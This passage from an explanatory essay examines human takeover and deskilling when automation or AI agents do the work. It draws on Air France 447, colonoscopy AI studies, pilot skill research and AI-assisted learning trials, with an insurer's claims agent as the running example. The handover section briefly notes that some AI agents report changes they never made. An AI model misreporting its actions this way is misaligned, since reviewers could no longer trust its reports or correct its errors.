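Waymo had already tried to stop its cars from passing school buses. Its recall filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes a fault in which cars stopped for a school bus, then drove on because the software wrongly determined that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. A change in how the software predicted other road users' behaviour had triggered the fault. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025.

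The January incident happened two months later, and a worker's wrong answer contributed to it. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began a formal review of whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents it is examining took place after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA may still find that the update fixed the fault it targeted and that the later incidents had other causes.

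Either way, finding one cause did not make it safe for the cars to keep driving around school buses. The insurer could make the same mistake if it taught its agent to look for business policies and then assumed home businesses were no longer a problem. It should first run the corrected agent on a few dozen old claims involving home businesses, and have reviewers check the next ones the agent settles.

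### Air France 447

The crew of Air France flight 447 had to take direct control with almost no time to work out what had happened. The flight left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009, carrying 228 people. Early the next morning, over the Atlantic, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft fell into the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing everyone on board.

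The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in charge, one flying and the other monitoring and helping. The timeline below comes from the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority.

| Time after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The autopilot disconnects. The copilot who is flying takes the controls and soon raises the nose. |
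| 11 seconds | The other copilot says, "we've lost the speeds". |
| 31 seconds | The speed on the left display becomes valid again. The aircraft has climbed about 2,000 feet and is still climbing. |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The copilot who is flying keeps raising the nose. |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns. Within seconds the warning stops, although the aircraft is still stalled. |
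| About 2 minutes 12 seconds | The copilot who is flying lowers the nose. The speeds become valid and the warning starts again. |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea. |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The remedy is to lower the nose, which the copilot did only briefly.

The crew made mistakes at nearly every step. They needed to keep the aircraft steady to contain the problem, but the copilot who was flying made large control movements and put it into a climb. The other copilot began reading out fault messages before the flight was stable. He noticed the climb and told his colleague to descend, but then went back to looking for the fault. Neither copilot named the procedure for unreliable airspeed or mentioned the stall warning.

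One attempted repair also kept a wrong speed on a pilot's display for longer. The copilot who was monitoring switched his colleague's display to another source of speed data, apparently to give him a valid reading, but the original source was about to recover.

#### Skill, information and design

The raised nose is strong evidence of poor handling, but both copilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months. The exercise had none of the fault messages that filled the screen on the real flight, and the BEA suggests that this difference may explain why they didn't connect the lost airspeed readings with the procedure. They may have learned to recognise the fault only as it appeared in the exercise.

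The pilots also had poor information. They saw no message that the speed readings were unreliable. The screen showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led them to fear flying too fast. The flight director, a display that guides the pilot's movements, was showing a nose-up command when the stall warning started. Another alarm had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds, so they may not have noticed the stall warning. Each pilot had a separate control stick, and neither could easily see what the other was doing with it.

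The stall warning was also misleading. It stopped when the measured speeds became invalid and returned when the copilot lowered the nose, so the correct action appeared to cause the stall.

BEA found that in earlier incidents, nearly all the crews who heard a stall warning considered it surprising and irrelevant, so it is hard to blame the accident on two unusually weak pilots. Better equipment might have prevented the emergency. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that Airbus and Air France knew about deficiencies in the probes and had begun replacing them two days before the accident, but European regulators had decided not to make the change compulsory.

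The accident shows that trained people at the controls can still fail to take over when the situation looks different from their training. It can't show whether the pilots had lost a skill by relying on the autopilot or had never fully acquired it, because nobody had measured how well they handled such a failure earlier in their careers. Research on pilots' manual and cognitive skills can address that question better.

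The insurer's reviewers could make some of the same errors as the crew, such as looking for the cause while the agent keeps sending payments, or changing a setting without telling a colleague.

### What to hand over

When the captain came back, the copilots told him that they had no valid indications. They did not tell him that the stall warning had been sounding for most of the past minute, or that the aircraft had climbed steeply before it began to fall. He had nearly 11,000 hours of flying experience, but he needed those facts to use it.

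A reviewer who takes over from an agent is in a similar position, usually with more time. A good handover gives five things, which for the bakery claim might look like this:

| Item | Handover note |
|---|---|
| Goal | Settle the water damage at a house with a bakery on the ground floor. |
| Actions taken | Offered the family $9,400 by email at 10:12. Closed the business claim as a duplicate. Scheduled the payment. |
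| What is uncertain | Whether the household policy covers three commercial ovens. Nobody has inspected them. |
| What can be undone | The payment, until 5 PM, and the closed claim. Not the email. |
| Time left | 40 minutes until the payment goes out. The family has no working kitchen. |

The goal should come from the customer's request and the insurer's instructions, because the agent may have misunderstood them. A program outside the agent should fill in the actions from the payment, email and claims systems, since some agents report changes they never made. The same program can work out what is reversible and when each deadline falls. An agent can be wrong about what is reversible, as Lemkin found.

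Uncertainty is the hardest item to fill in, because an agent can't report a problem it hasn't noticed, such as the one with the ovens. The note should list what nobody has checked as well as what the agent doubts. It should also separate facts from the agent's explanation of them. A reviewer who reads "three ovens on the estimate" can still think of a bakery, whereas "large kitchen, covered by household policy" passes on the agent's mistake.

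The note has to be short enough to read in the time left. If the payment goes out in two minutes, the reviewer needs the deadline and a button that holds the payment, and can read the rest afterwards.

It must also be clear to both sides who is in control. On flight 447, the monitoring copilot briefly took the controls, and his colleague took them back almost at once without saying so. At the insurer, the system should lock the agent out of the claim from the moment a reviewer accepts it until the reviewer hands it back. Otherwise, if the reviewer cancels the $9,400 payment, the agent may find an approved claim with no payment and send it again.

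## Whether experienced people lose the skill

Suppose the insurer's 20 reviewers all settled claims by hand for ten years and have spent the past year checking the agent's work. One of them takes over the bakery claim and underpays the family by $5,300. She may have forgotten how to settle a claim, but she may also have stopped trying as hard or lacked a fact she needed.

### Lost skill, low effort and missing context

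*Lost skill*, or deskilling, means that someone can no longer do a task she once could, because she has stopped doing it. For example, the reviewer may have forgotten how to split a loss between two policies. *Low effort* means that she still could do the task but doesn't, perhaps because she has got used to software looking things up for her after a year with the agent. *Missing context* means that she has the skill and makes the effort but lacks current information, such as a change to the business policy in March.

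Practice can restore a lost skill, and a briefing can supply missing context. Low effort is harder to fix because training does little for someone who already knows what to do.

All three lead to the same wrong payment, so error figures alone can't distinguish them. A study that could would need several measurements:

- the same people's unaided performance (how well they do the task without the automated help) before the automation arrives and again later, on equally hard cases
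- the same tests for similar people who never had the automation
- a measure of effort, such as the time spent on each case, and a retest that gives people a strong reason to try
- another retest after a full briefing

The cases compared need to be equally hard because people tend to get more help with harder ones. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* warns that this can make help look harmful when the cases were just difficult. It also argues that a doctor's accuracy when using the AI is not evidence of the doctor's own reasoning, because a right answer may come from the AI or from two errors that cancel out.

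Suppose the insurer's reviewers settle 90% of a set of test claims correctly before the agent is introduced and 80% a year later. At a branch without an agent, adjusters fall from 90% to 87%, perhaps because the later claims are a little harder. The agent can therefore explain at most 7 of the 10 points. A briefing on the new policy wording raises the reviewers to 83%, and adding a bonus for accuracy raises them to 85%. This suggests that missing context accounts for 3 points, low effort for 2, and lost skill for the 2 that remain between 85% and 87%. Real results would be harder to interpret, because a bonus may not bring out people's full effort and each test gives them some practice.

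None of the studies below measured all of this, and most measured only part of it.

### A fall in detection in Poland

Much of the direct evidence on whether experienced people lose skill when they use AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for polyps, growths on the lining, and especially for adenomas, the polyps that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspected polyps on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

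Nobody knows how many of the patients had an adenoma, so the detection rate is not a hit rate. It can change when the patients change, even if the doctor's skill stays the same.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the change, excluding each centre's first 100 procedures under the new arrangement. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

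Detection without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy did not change.

The patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the extra work could also have lowered detection by leaving doctors tired or short of time.

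The results with the AI switched on do not settle whether the doctors lost skill. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those colonoscopies, compared with 22.4% without the AI in the same months and 28.4% before it was introduced. The doctors could have become worse, with the AI making up part of the loss, or the new patients could have had fewer adenomas, with the AI helping a little.

Budzyń and colleagues also suggest, based on these figures, that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group have already become worse from using it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

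The fall also varied widely between doctors and centres. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be chance. The women account for nearly two-thirds of the overall fall. The centres with the highest rates beforehand also fell the most. Groups whose rates are unusually high in autumn by chance will tend to have lower rates in winter, with or without AI, and the researchers acknowledge that this regression to the mean could explain the large falls at those centres.

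#### Skill or effort

Even if the doctors did get worse, they may not have lost any skill. They still performed nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, so they had plenty of practice, and three months is a short time to forget something learned over decades. Osmani wonders whether they had changed their habits instead.

Budzyń and colleagues lean towards low effort as the explanation, although their title uses the word "deskilling". They suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. Fortune (2025) reports that Romańczyk, who led the study with Budzyń, also partly blamed the fall on overreliance. The researchers cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was on, which fits this account but doesn't show what happens once the AI is off.

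Withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out, is one measure of effort, but the Polish study had no data on it. Zhou points out that a change in withdrawal time could have affected detection considerably. Low effort or a crowded schedule would be the likely cause of the drop in detection if the doctors had spent less time looking, but lost skill would be more plausible if they had spent just as long.

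Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another reading in a letter to the journal that has the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what the tool does well and focus more on other parts of the job. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. Preserving those skills is a demanding requirement for an insurer, whose reviewers are there precisely for the cases the agent gets wrong.

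In their reply, the Polish researchers call their work hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to test whether the effect is real. That seems a fair description of a before-and-after comparison.

### No lasting fall in Japan or Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese hospital for three years. The hospital installed AI in half of its examination units, so the doctors regularly worked both with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors, none of them novices, performed these 4,712 procedures.

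Misawa, Kudo and colleagues (2025) tracked doctors' performance with a cumulative sum, a running score of how they did against an acceptable standard. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived got better at working without it. Those who started below 25% stayed about the same. Over the whole study, the detection rate was 40.5% with AI and 32.4% without, according to their conference abstract, *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection*.

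Three years is long enough for a slow loss to appear, but also long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. If ordinary experience raised their detection by four points and the AI lowered it by two, the study would show a gain. A group of similar doctors who never used AI would have revealed this, but the study had none. An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that it comes from a single centre and that developers of the AI system were on the research team. (The editorial also states that the Polish fall was greatest among less experienced doctors, which is wrong, since all 19 were highly experienced.)

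There is also a dispute about what the Japanese doctors found. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that doctors detected more large adenomas and more cancers without AI than with it, and suggested that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. They argue that these counts are small, and that the cancers, which averaged 20.6 millimetres across, were too large for the AI to have made much difference. They think the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching missed.

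That is a reasonable answer, but it also weakens the reassuring result. If sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI, the unaided detection rate there would overstate the doctors' skill.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) compares how often doctors found polyps before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies over the three phases. Six of them had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. These experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. None of the changes was statistically significant. The seven less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but they also showed no clear lasting gain or loss.

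Results for individual doctors varied widely. One experienced doctor fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, and another rose from 14.3% to 27.7% but did only 47 colonoscopies in the last phase. Three of the six rose and three fell, which is about what chance would produce. An insurer that tests each reviewer on a few dozen claims would see similar swings and should not draw strong conclusions from them.

### Why the results differ

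| | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 53, no novices | 13, of whom 6 experienced |
| Unaided work after AI arrived | Alternated with AI work for 3 months | Alternated with AI work for 3 years | After the AI had gone |
| What counted as a find | Any adenoma | Any adenoma | Any polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Did not decline | 28.3% before, 27.2% after (experienced doctors) |

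Timing may explain part of the difference. The Polish doctors switched between days with and without AI, so they could have carried a habit of waiting for the AI's marks from one day to the next. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. If so, low effort or a change of habit is a better explanation than lost skill. But the experienced Norwegian doctors performed 1,045 colonoscopies after losing the AI, so they could have been rusty for the first few dozen and regained their skill without much effect on the average.

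Switching back and forth can't be the whole explanation, because the Japanese doctors also switched and didn't decline. They worked at a single hospital with much higher detection rates, and the study followed them long enough that a dip in the first three months might not show.

The outcome measure could also matter. The Norwegian study counted only polyps that doctors judged to be at least 5 millimetres across, and it didn't require laboratory confirmation of what they were. AI helps mainly with smaller growths. If doctors who get used to AI stop noticing the smallest adenomas, the Polish measure would show the decline but the Norwegian one would not. The Polish doctors' rate of detecting advanced adenomas stayed steady, which fits this explanation.

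*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, but the Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than they appear to, because both have wide margins of error. Leaving aside the different measures, a fall from about 28% to between 23% and 26% would fit the published ranges of both studies. The Norwegian study therefore doesn't rule out a moderate loss among experienced doctors, and the Polish study doesn't establish a large one.

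There is little other evidence from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats results like the Polish one as a signal that needs testing, and *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* found no direct evidence of deskilling among people who perform ultrasound scans.

The colonoscopy studies also test a milder form of automation than an agent. The AI marks suspicious spots, but the doctor still steers the camera, inspects the bowel and removes the polyps. The insurer's agent handles the whole claim, so its reviewers lose far more practice than any of these doctors did. A finding that the doctors lost no skill would therefore be only limited evidence that the reviewers will keep theirs.

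### What pilots keep and what they forget

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and researchers have tested more of their skills. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes an early study in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying at all for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of where they were and recognising abnormal situations.

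Casner and colleagues tested whether automation has a similar effect on pilots who fly all the time. They put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged 17,844 flying hours, in a simulator and took away various kinds of automatic help. All 16 had practised flying by hand on basic instruments in training, but only two still did so even sometimes.

The pilots mostly controlled the aircraft well. While arriving at the airport without the autopilot or the flight director, they left their assigned course once in 48 opportunities and their assigned altitude five times. They controlled speed less reliably, especially when they had to break off a landing and climb away. In one of the two conditions that tested this, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots.

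Navigation went much worse. A flight computer normally follows the route, and none of the pilots still practised navigating with radio beacons alone. When they had to do so, nearly all could still tune a beacon and fly to it, but they had trouble keeping track of the flight and working out what had to happen next. Four failed to set the final course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

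The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally point out the fault:

| Fault | Remarked on a problem | Checked other instruments | Went off altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| All airspeeds wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

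Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many still followed the faulty instrument. Unreliable airspeed also started the emergency on Air France flight 447. When the pilots in the study faced this fault, 15 of the 16 relied on the false readings until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times. Most correctly lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. For pilots, as for claims reviewers, noticing a fault and dealing with it seem to be separate abilities.

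Seven pilots said that their airline's regular training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers a few familiar failures and doesn't prepare pilots for others.

#### What the pilots were thinking about

Every two minutes or so, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds wandered 20% of the time when the flight computer was navigating and 5% when it wasn't. Pilots whose minds wandered more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed indication failed (0.76).

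Casner and colleagues take this to mean that pilots keep their mental skills if they actively follow what the automation does, and lose them if they let it run unattended. If so, the insurer's reviewers could keep their skills by working through each settlement, without settling claims by hand. But the correlations come from only 16 people. Pilots whose minds wander may be less attentive in general, in which case they would have done badly even without years of automation.

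A more basic problem is that nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers. All of them reported thorough training in navigation, so they could probably do it well once. The study can't show how well, or how much of the decline came from automation rather than age or time. The pilots were also volunteers, and stronger pilots may be more willing to be tested.

### Recent practice and total experience

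In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues avoided most of the volunteer problem by choosing nearly all their pilots at random and having the airline schedule them. They compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had more flying hours, about 15,000 against 3,400, but had averaged only 3.4 landings in the past month, against 16.6 for the first officers.

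Each pilot flew a simulated approach to Munich during which the autopilot failed. Seven of the 27 captains (26%) strayed outside the limits for a licence test, compared with two of the 30 first officers (7%). The captains' typical deviation from the ideal path was also more than twice as large as the first officers'.

The captains were also 20 years older than the first officers, had left flight school much longer ago and flew a heavier aircraft. To help separate some of these influences, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups, and again found that recent practice was the stronger predictor of precise flying. Ebbatson's earlier research, which Haslbeck and colleagues summarise, had also found that manual flying in the few weeks before a test influenced the result more than the hours a pilot had accumulated over a career.

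These results seem to contradict Casner and colleagues, who found that control skills hold up well. The findings differ partly because the studies measured errors with different precision. Casner and colleagues counted an altitude error only when a pilot was more than 300 feet off, while Haslbeck and colleagues measured small departures from the landing path. A rusty pilot can drift slightly on the approach and still reach the runway. But the lapses were not all minor, since a quarter of the captains would have failed a licence test.

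Pilots may not notice that their skills have declined. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills*, had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation, and their performance fell below the standard for an airline licence. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, the pilots had rated their own skills more highly than the results justified. An insurer will therefore learn little by asking its reviewers whether they can still settle a claim by hand.

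These studies compared people who practise a lot with people who practise little, or compared pilots with a fixed standard. None followed the same pilots over the years. The results are good evidence that practice and performance are correlated, but weaker evidence that automation has caused pilots to lose skill. Long-haul captains, for example, make few landings mainly because their flights are long, so they would get little landing practice even without an autopilot.

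### Office work and AI agents

Settling a claim takes almost no hand-eye skill, so the results on mental skills matter more to the insurer. A 1998 meta-analysis of earlier studies on skills that people had stopped using altogether supports this distinction between mental and physical skills. Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that people lost more skill the longer they went without practice, and that the loss was greater for mental tasks than for physical ones.

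A 2018 case study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues is closer to the insurer's situation. A company stopped using software that had handled the accounting for its fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. The accountants had to take the work back, but they had lost much of their understanding of it. The study covers only one company and includes no test of what the accountants could do before the software arrived, but it shows that the problem also occurs outside cockpits.

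The evidence is even thinner for people who oversee AI agents. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested how well people found errors in individual sessions, Yan's participants supervised one simulated day, and Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers about their habits. None of these studies measured how well people did the work without an agent before and after months of using one, so they can't show whether overseeing an agent makes people worse at the job or keeps them in practice.

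More than half the users in *Hedwig* worried about losing their understanding of the code. That worry is at least partly about missing context. A developer who doesn't know how a particular program fits together may still be able to write one like it, and could catch up by reading the code. The developer would have lost a skill if they could no longer write a similar program from scratch. A study could test for this by giving developers a new task without an agent and comparing the results with their work from before they had one.

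### Which skills are most at risk

The skills most at risk are probably those for working out what is going on: keeping track of a case, noticing what is missing and finding the cause of a problem. Experienced pilots struggled most with these skills when they flew without automation, and the skills are a large part of what the insurer's agent now does. It is fairly certain that many pilots are weak at them. Automation likely caused the weakness, though this is unproven, and it is a reasonable guess that claims reviewers would develop the same weakness.

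The habit of searching carefully may fade sooner, within three months if the Polish result is real. It may come back quickly once people have to rely on it, as the Norwegian result hints. Well-learned routine skills, such as subtracting a deductible and issuing a payment, should last longest. Reviewers who rarely use these skills may become slow and imprecise, like the long-haul captains, before they become unable to do the job.

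The insurer can't infer a rate of decline from this evidence, but it can work out what a decline would cost. Detection in Poland fell by about a fifth. If the reviewers' hit rate fell in the same proportion, from 75% to 59%, they would catch 25 of the 43 errors they see each day instead of 32, and the insurer would lose another $14,000 a day. The loss would be the same whether the reviewers had forgotten how to spot errors or had stopped looking for them, but practice on old claims would help much more if they had forgotten.

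## Whether newcomers still acquire the skill

All 20 of the insurer's reviewers settled claims by hand before the agent arrived, but their replacements may never have done so. An experienced reviewer who is rusty at splitting a loss between two policies might recover with some practice, but a newcomer who has never done it would have to learn from the beginning. The agent now does the work on which adjusters used to learn.

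The damage would also appear slowly. Suppose two experienced reviewers leave each year, and the newcomers who replace them catch 50% of the errors they see instead of 75%. After one year, the team still catches 72.5% of errors. It misses about one more a day, which the insurer would struggle to notice. After five years the team catches 62.5%. After ten it catches 50%, and the insurer is losing another $21,500 a day. If a good adjuster takes five years to train, an insurer that notices the problem in year five can't fix it until year ten.

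The 50% figure is made up. Nobody has measured how well people oversee an agent doing work they have never done themselves, but several studies have tested what people learn when AI helps them.

### Learning an unfamiliar programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly divided 52 software developers into two groups of 26. All used Python at least weekly, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. One was a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and the other retrieved records and handled any that were missing.

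Both groups had instructions and web search, and one group also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the complete answer on request. The researchers asked everyone to work as fast as possible. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where the researchers did the work. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. If the assistant made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in a hundred experiments. People with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be chance. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

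The gap was largest on debugging (finding out why code fails) and smallest on reading code. This is bad for oversight because diagnosing faults is a large part of a reviewer's job. People without the assistant ran into a median of three errors as they worked, compared with one for people who had it. Fixing some of those errors required understanding how Trio works. Shen and Tamkin think people learned to debug by getting stuck and then solving the problem. That explanation is sensible, but they had not planned to compare types of question, and each type had only a few questions.

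The participants were also new to Trio but not to programming. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. People without the assistant scored higher at every level of experience. Someone new to insurance has far more to learn than one library, and the experiment can't show how the loss would build up over years.

### Six ways of using the assistant

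The average of 50% hides a wide spread. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people who had the assistant into six groups:

| What people did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
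| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find mistakes or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The half of these people who used the assistant to understand the code averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people who had no assistant, while the other half averaged about 33%. Those who kept asking the assistant to check or fix their code learned the least and took the longest, even though they look busier than those who handed everything over. An insurance trainee who keeps asking the agent whether their work is right might do no better.

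Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more motivated or more able. The groups were also very small. Participants who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as those who pasted it, which suggests that thinking about the code mattered more than typing it.

In a larger study, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults 11 or 12 fraction problems, with or without GPT-5, then removed it without warning for the last three. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of those three problems, while the others solved 74%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, which may have left more weak participants in the AI group because they could use AI to reach three. In a second experiment,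 with 585 people, the researchers instead checked ability with an unaided test at the start, and the gap shrank to 71% for AI users and 77% for the others.

In that second experiment, people who said they had mainly used AI to get answers solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had used it for hints solved 76%. Both groups had done about equally well on the opening test, so a difference in ability is less likely to explain the gap, though their motivation may have differed. Most adults learned fractions at school, so part of the effect may reflect low effort rather than a failure to learn. In the first experiment, people who had lost access to the AI skipped 20% of the problems, compared with 11% for the others. The difference in skipping was smaller in the second experiment and could be due to chance.

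Both studies lasted about an hour or less and tested people straight afterwards, so they can't show what people would remember a month later or whether those who had used AI would catch up with more experience. Both also used a chat assistant, which people had to ask for each piece of help. Shen and Tamkin expect an agent to do more harm because it needs even less from the person. The 39% average among participants who handed everything over to the assistant supports this, but Shen and Tamkin did not test an agent.

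### Hints instead of answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) varied the design of the AI tool in a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. PsyPost reports that the trial ran in autumn 2023, across about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute mathematics sessions.

The pupils practised in three groups. One had only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same underlying model but included material from teachers and gave hints rather than answers. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

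| Group | Practice grades compared with textbook group | Exam grades compared with textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The guided tutor prevented the harm and more than doubled pupils' practice grades, but they learned no more than pupils with a textbook. Results achieved with AI are therefore a very poor measure of learning. If the insurer judges its trainees by the claims they settle with the agent's help, the trainees will look excellent whether or not they are learning.

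The trial is good evidence that design matters, because the tools were assigned to pupils at random. It can't show which feature mattered, because pupils got the teachers' material and the hints together. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that pupils who used AI, including the strongest, overestimated how much they had learned. Shen and Tamkin's developers judged their learning more accurately, and those who had the assistant reported learning less. Some said they had been "lazy" and wished they had paid more attention to the details.

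### Newcomers who kept what they learned

Two workplace studies suggest the opposite. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 customer-support staff as a large software company introduced an AI tool that suggested replies during live chats. Staff could edit or ignore the suggestions, and followed about 38% of them. With the tool, they resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the newest staff gained the most. Staff with the tool and two months in the job did as well as staff without it who had been there for more than six months.

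That probably wasn't only reliance on the tool. When it failed, for anything from a few minutes to a few hours, staff still handled chats faster than they had before they started using it. The gain was slight after a month of use and larger after three months, as one would expect if they were learning. It appeared only among staff who had followed the tool's suggestions closely from the start. The researchers suggest that these staff tried new phrasings and saw how customers reacted, while those who ignored the suggestions did not.

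The outage evidence is weaker than the rest of the study. Outages were rare and did not occur at random. Chats seemed to speed up more during outages (15–25%) than when the tool was working (10–15%). Learning can't explain that difference, which suggests that staff were handling different kinds of chat during outages. The researchers could measure only how long these chats took, and a quick chat may leave the customer's problem unsolved. The tool was also an early one (one outage dates from September 2020), and a weak tool leaves people more to work out for themselves.

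The tool shortened chats by 15% on the problems a person had met least often and by 10% on the ones they knew best, so it can apparently provide experience that a newcomer lacks. Across the company, though, the benefit was greatest for moderately rare topics and smaller for the rarest, where the tool had fewer examples to learn from. The house with the bakery is probably one of the rarest cases.

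The other study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), compared six new doctors in Poland who had learned colonoscopy under supervision, three with an AI system that marked suspected polyps and three without. It examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies each doctor performed without AI after training. Doctors who had trained with AI found at least one adenoma in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. The AI-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, although inspection time was missing for 38% of the patients.

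Orzeszko and colleagues think that the system's many false alarms may have helped. A trainee who has to decide whether each mark is really a polyp may develop the habit of looking carefully. Experienced doctors already have their own habits, so they may not benefit in the same way.

The result is less certain than the six thousand patients make it look, because each group had only three doctors, and one talented or badly taught doctor could account for much of the difference. The doctors had various mentors at a single centre and were not randomly assigned to a method, and the researchers had no record of how well they detected adenomas during training. In the Norwegian trial, by contrast, the less experienced doctors kept no clear gain.

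### What the learner still has to do

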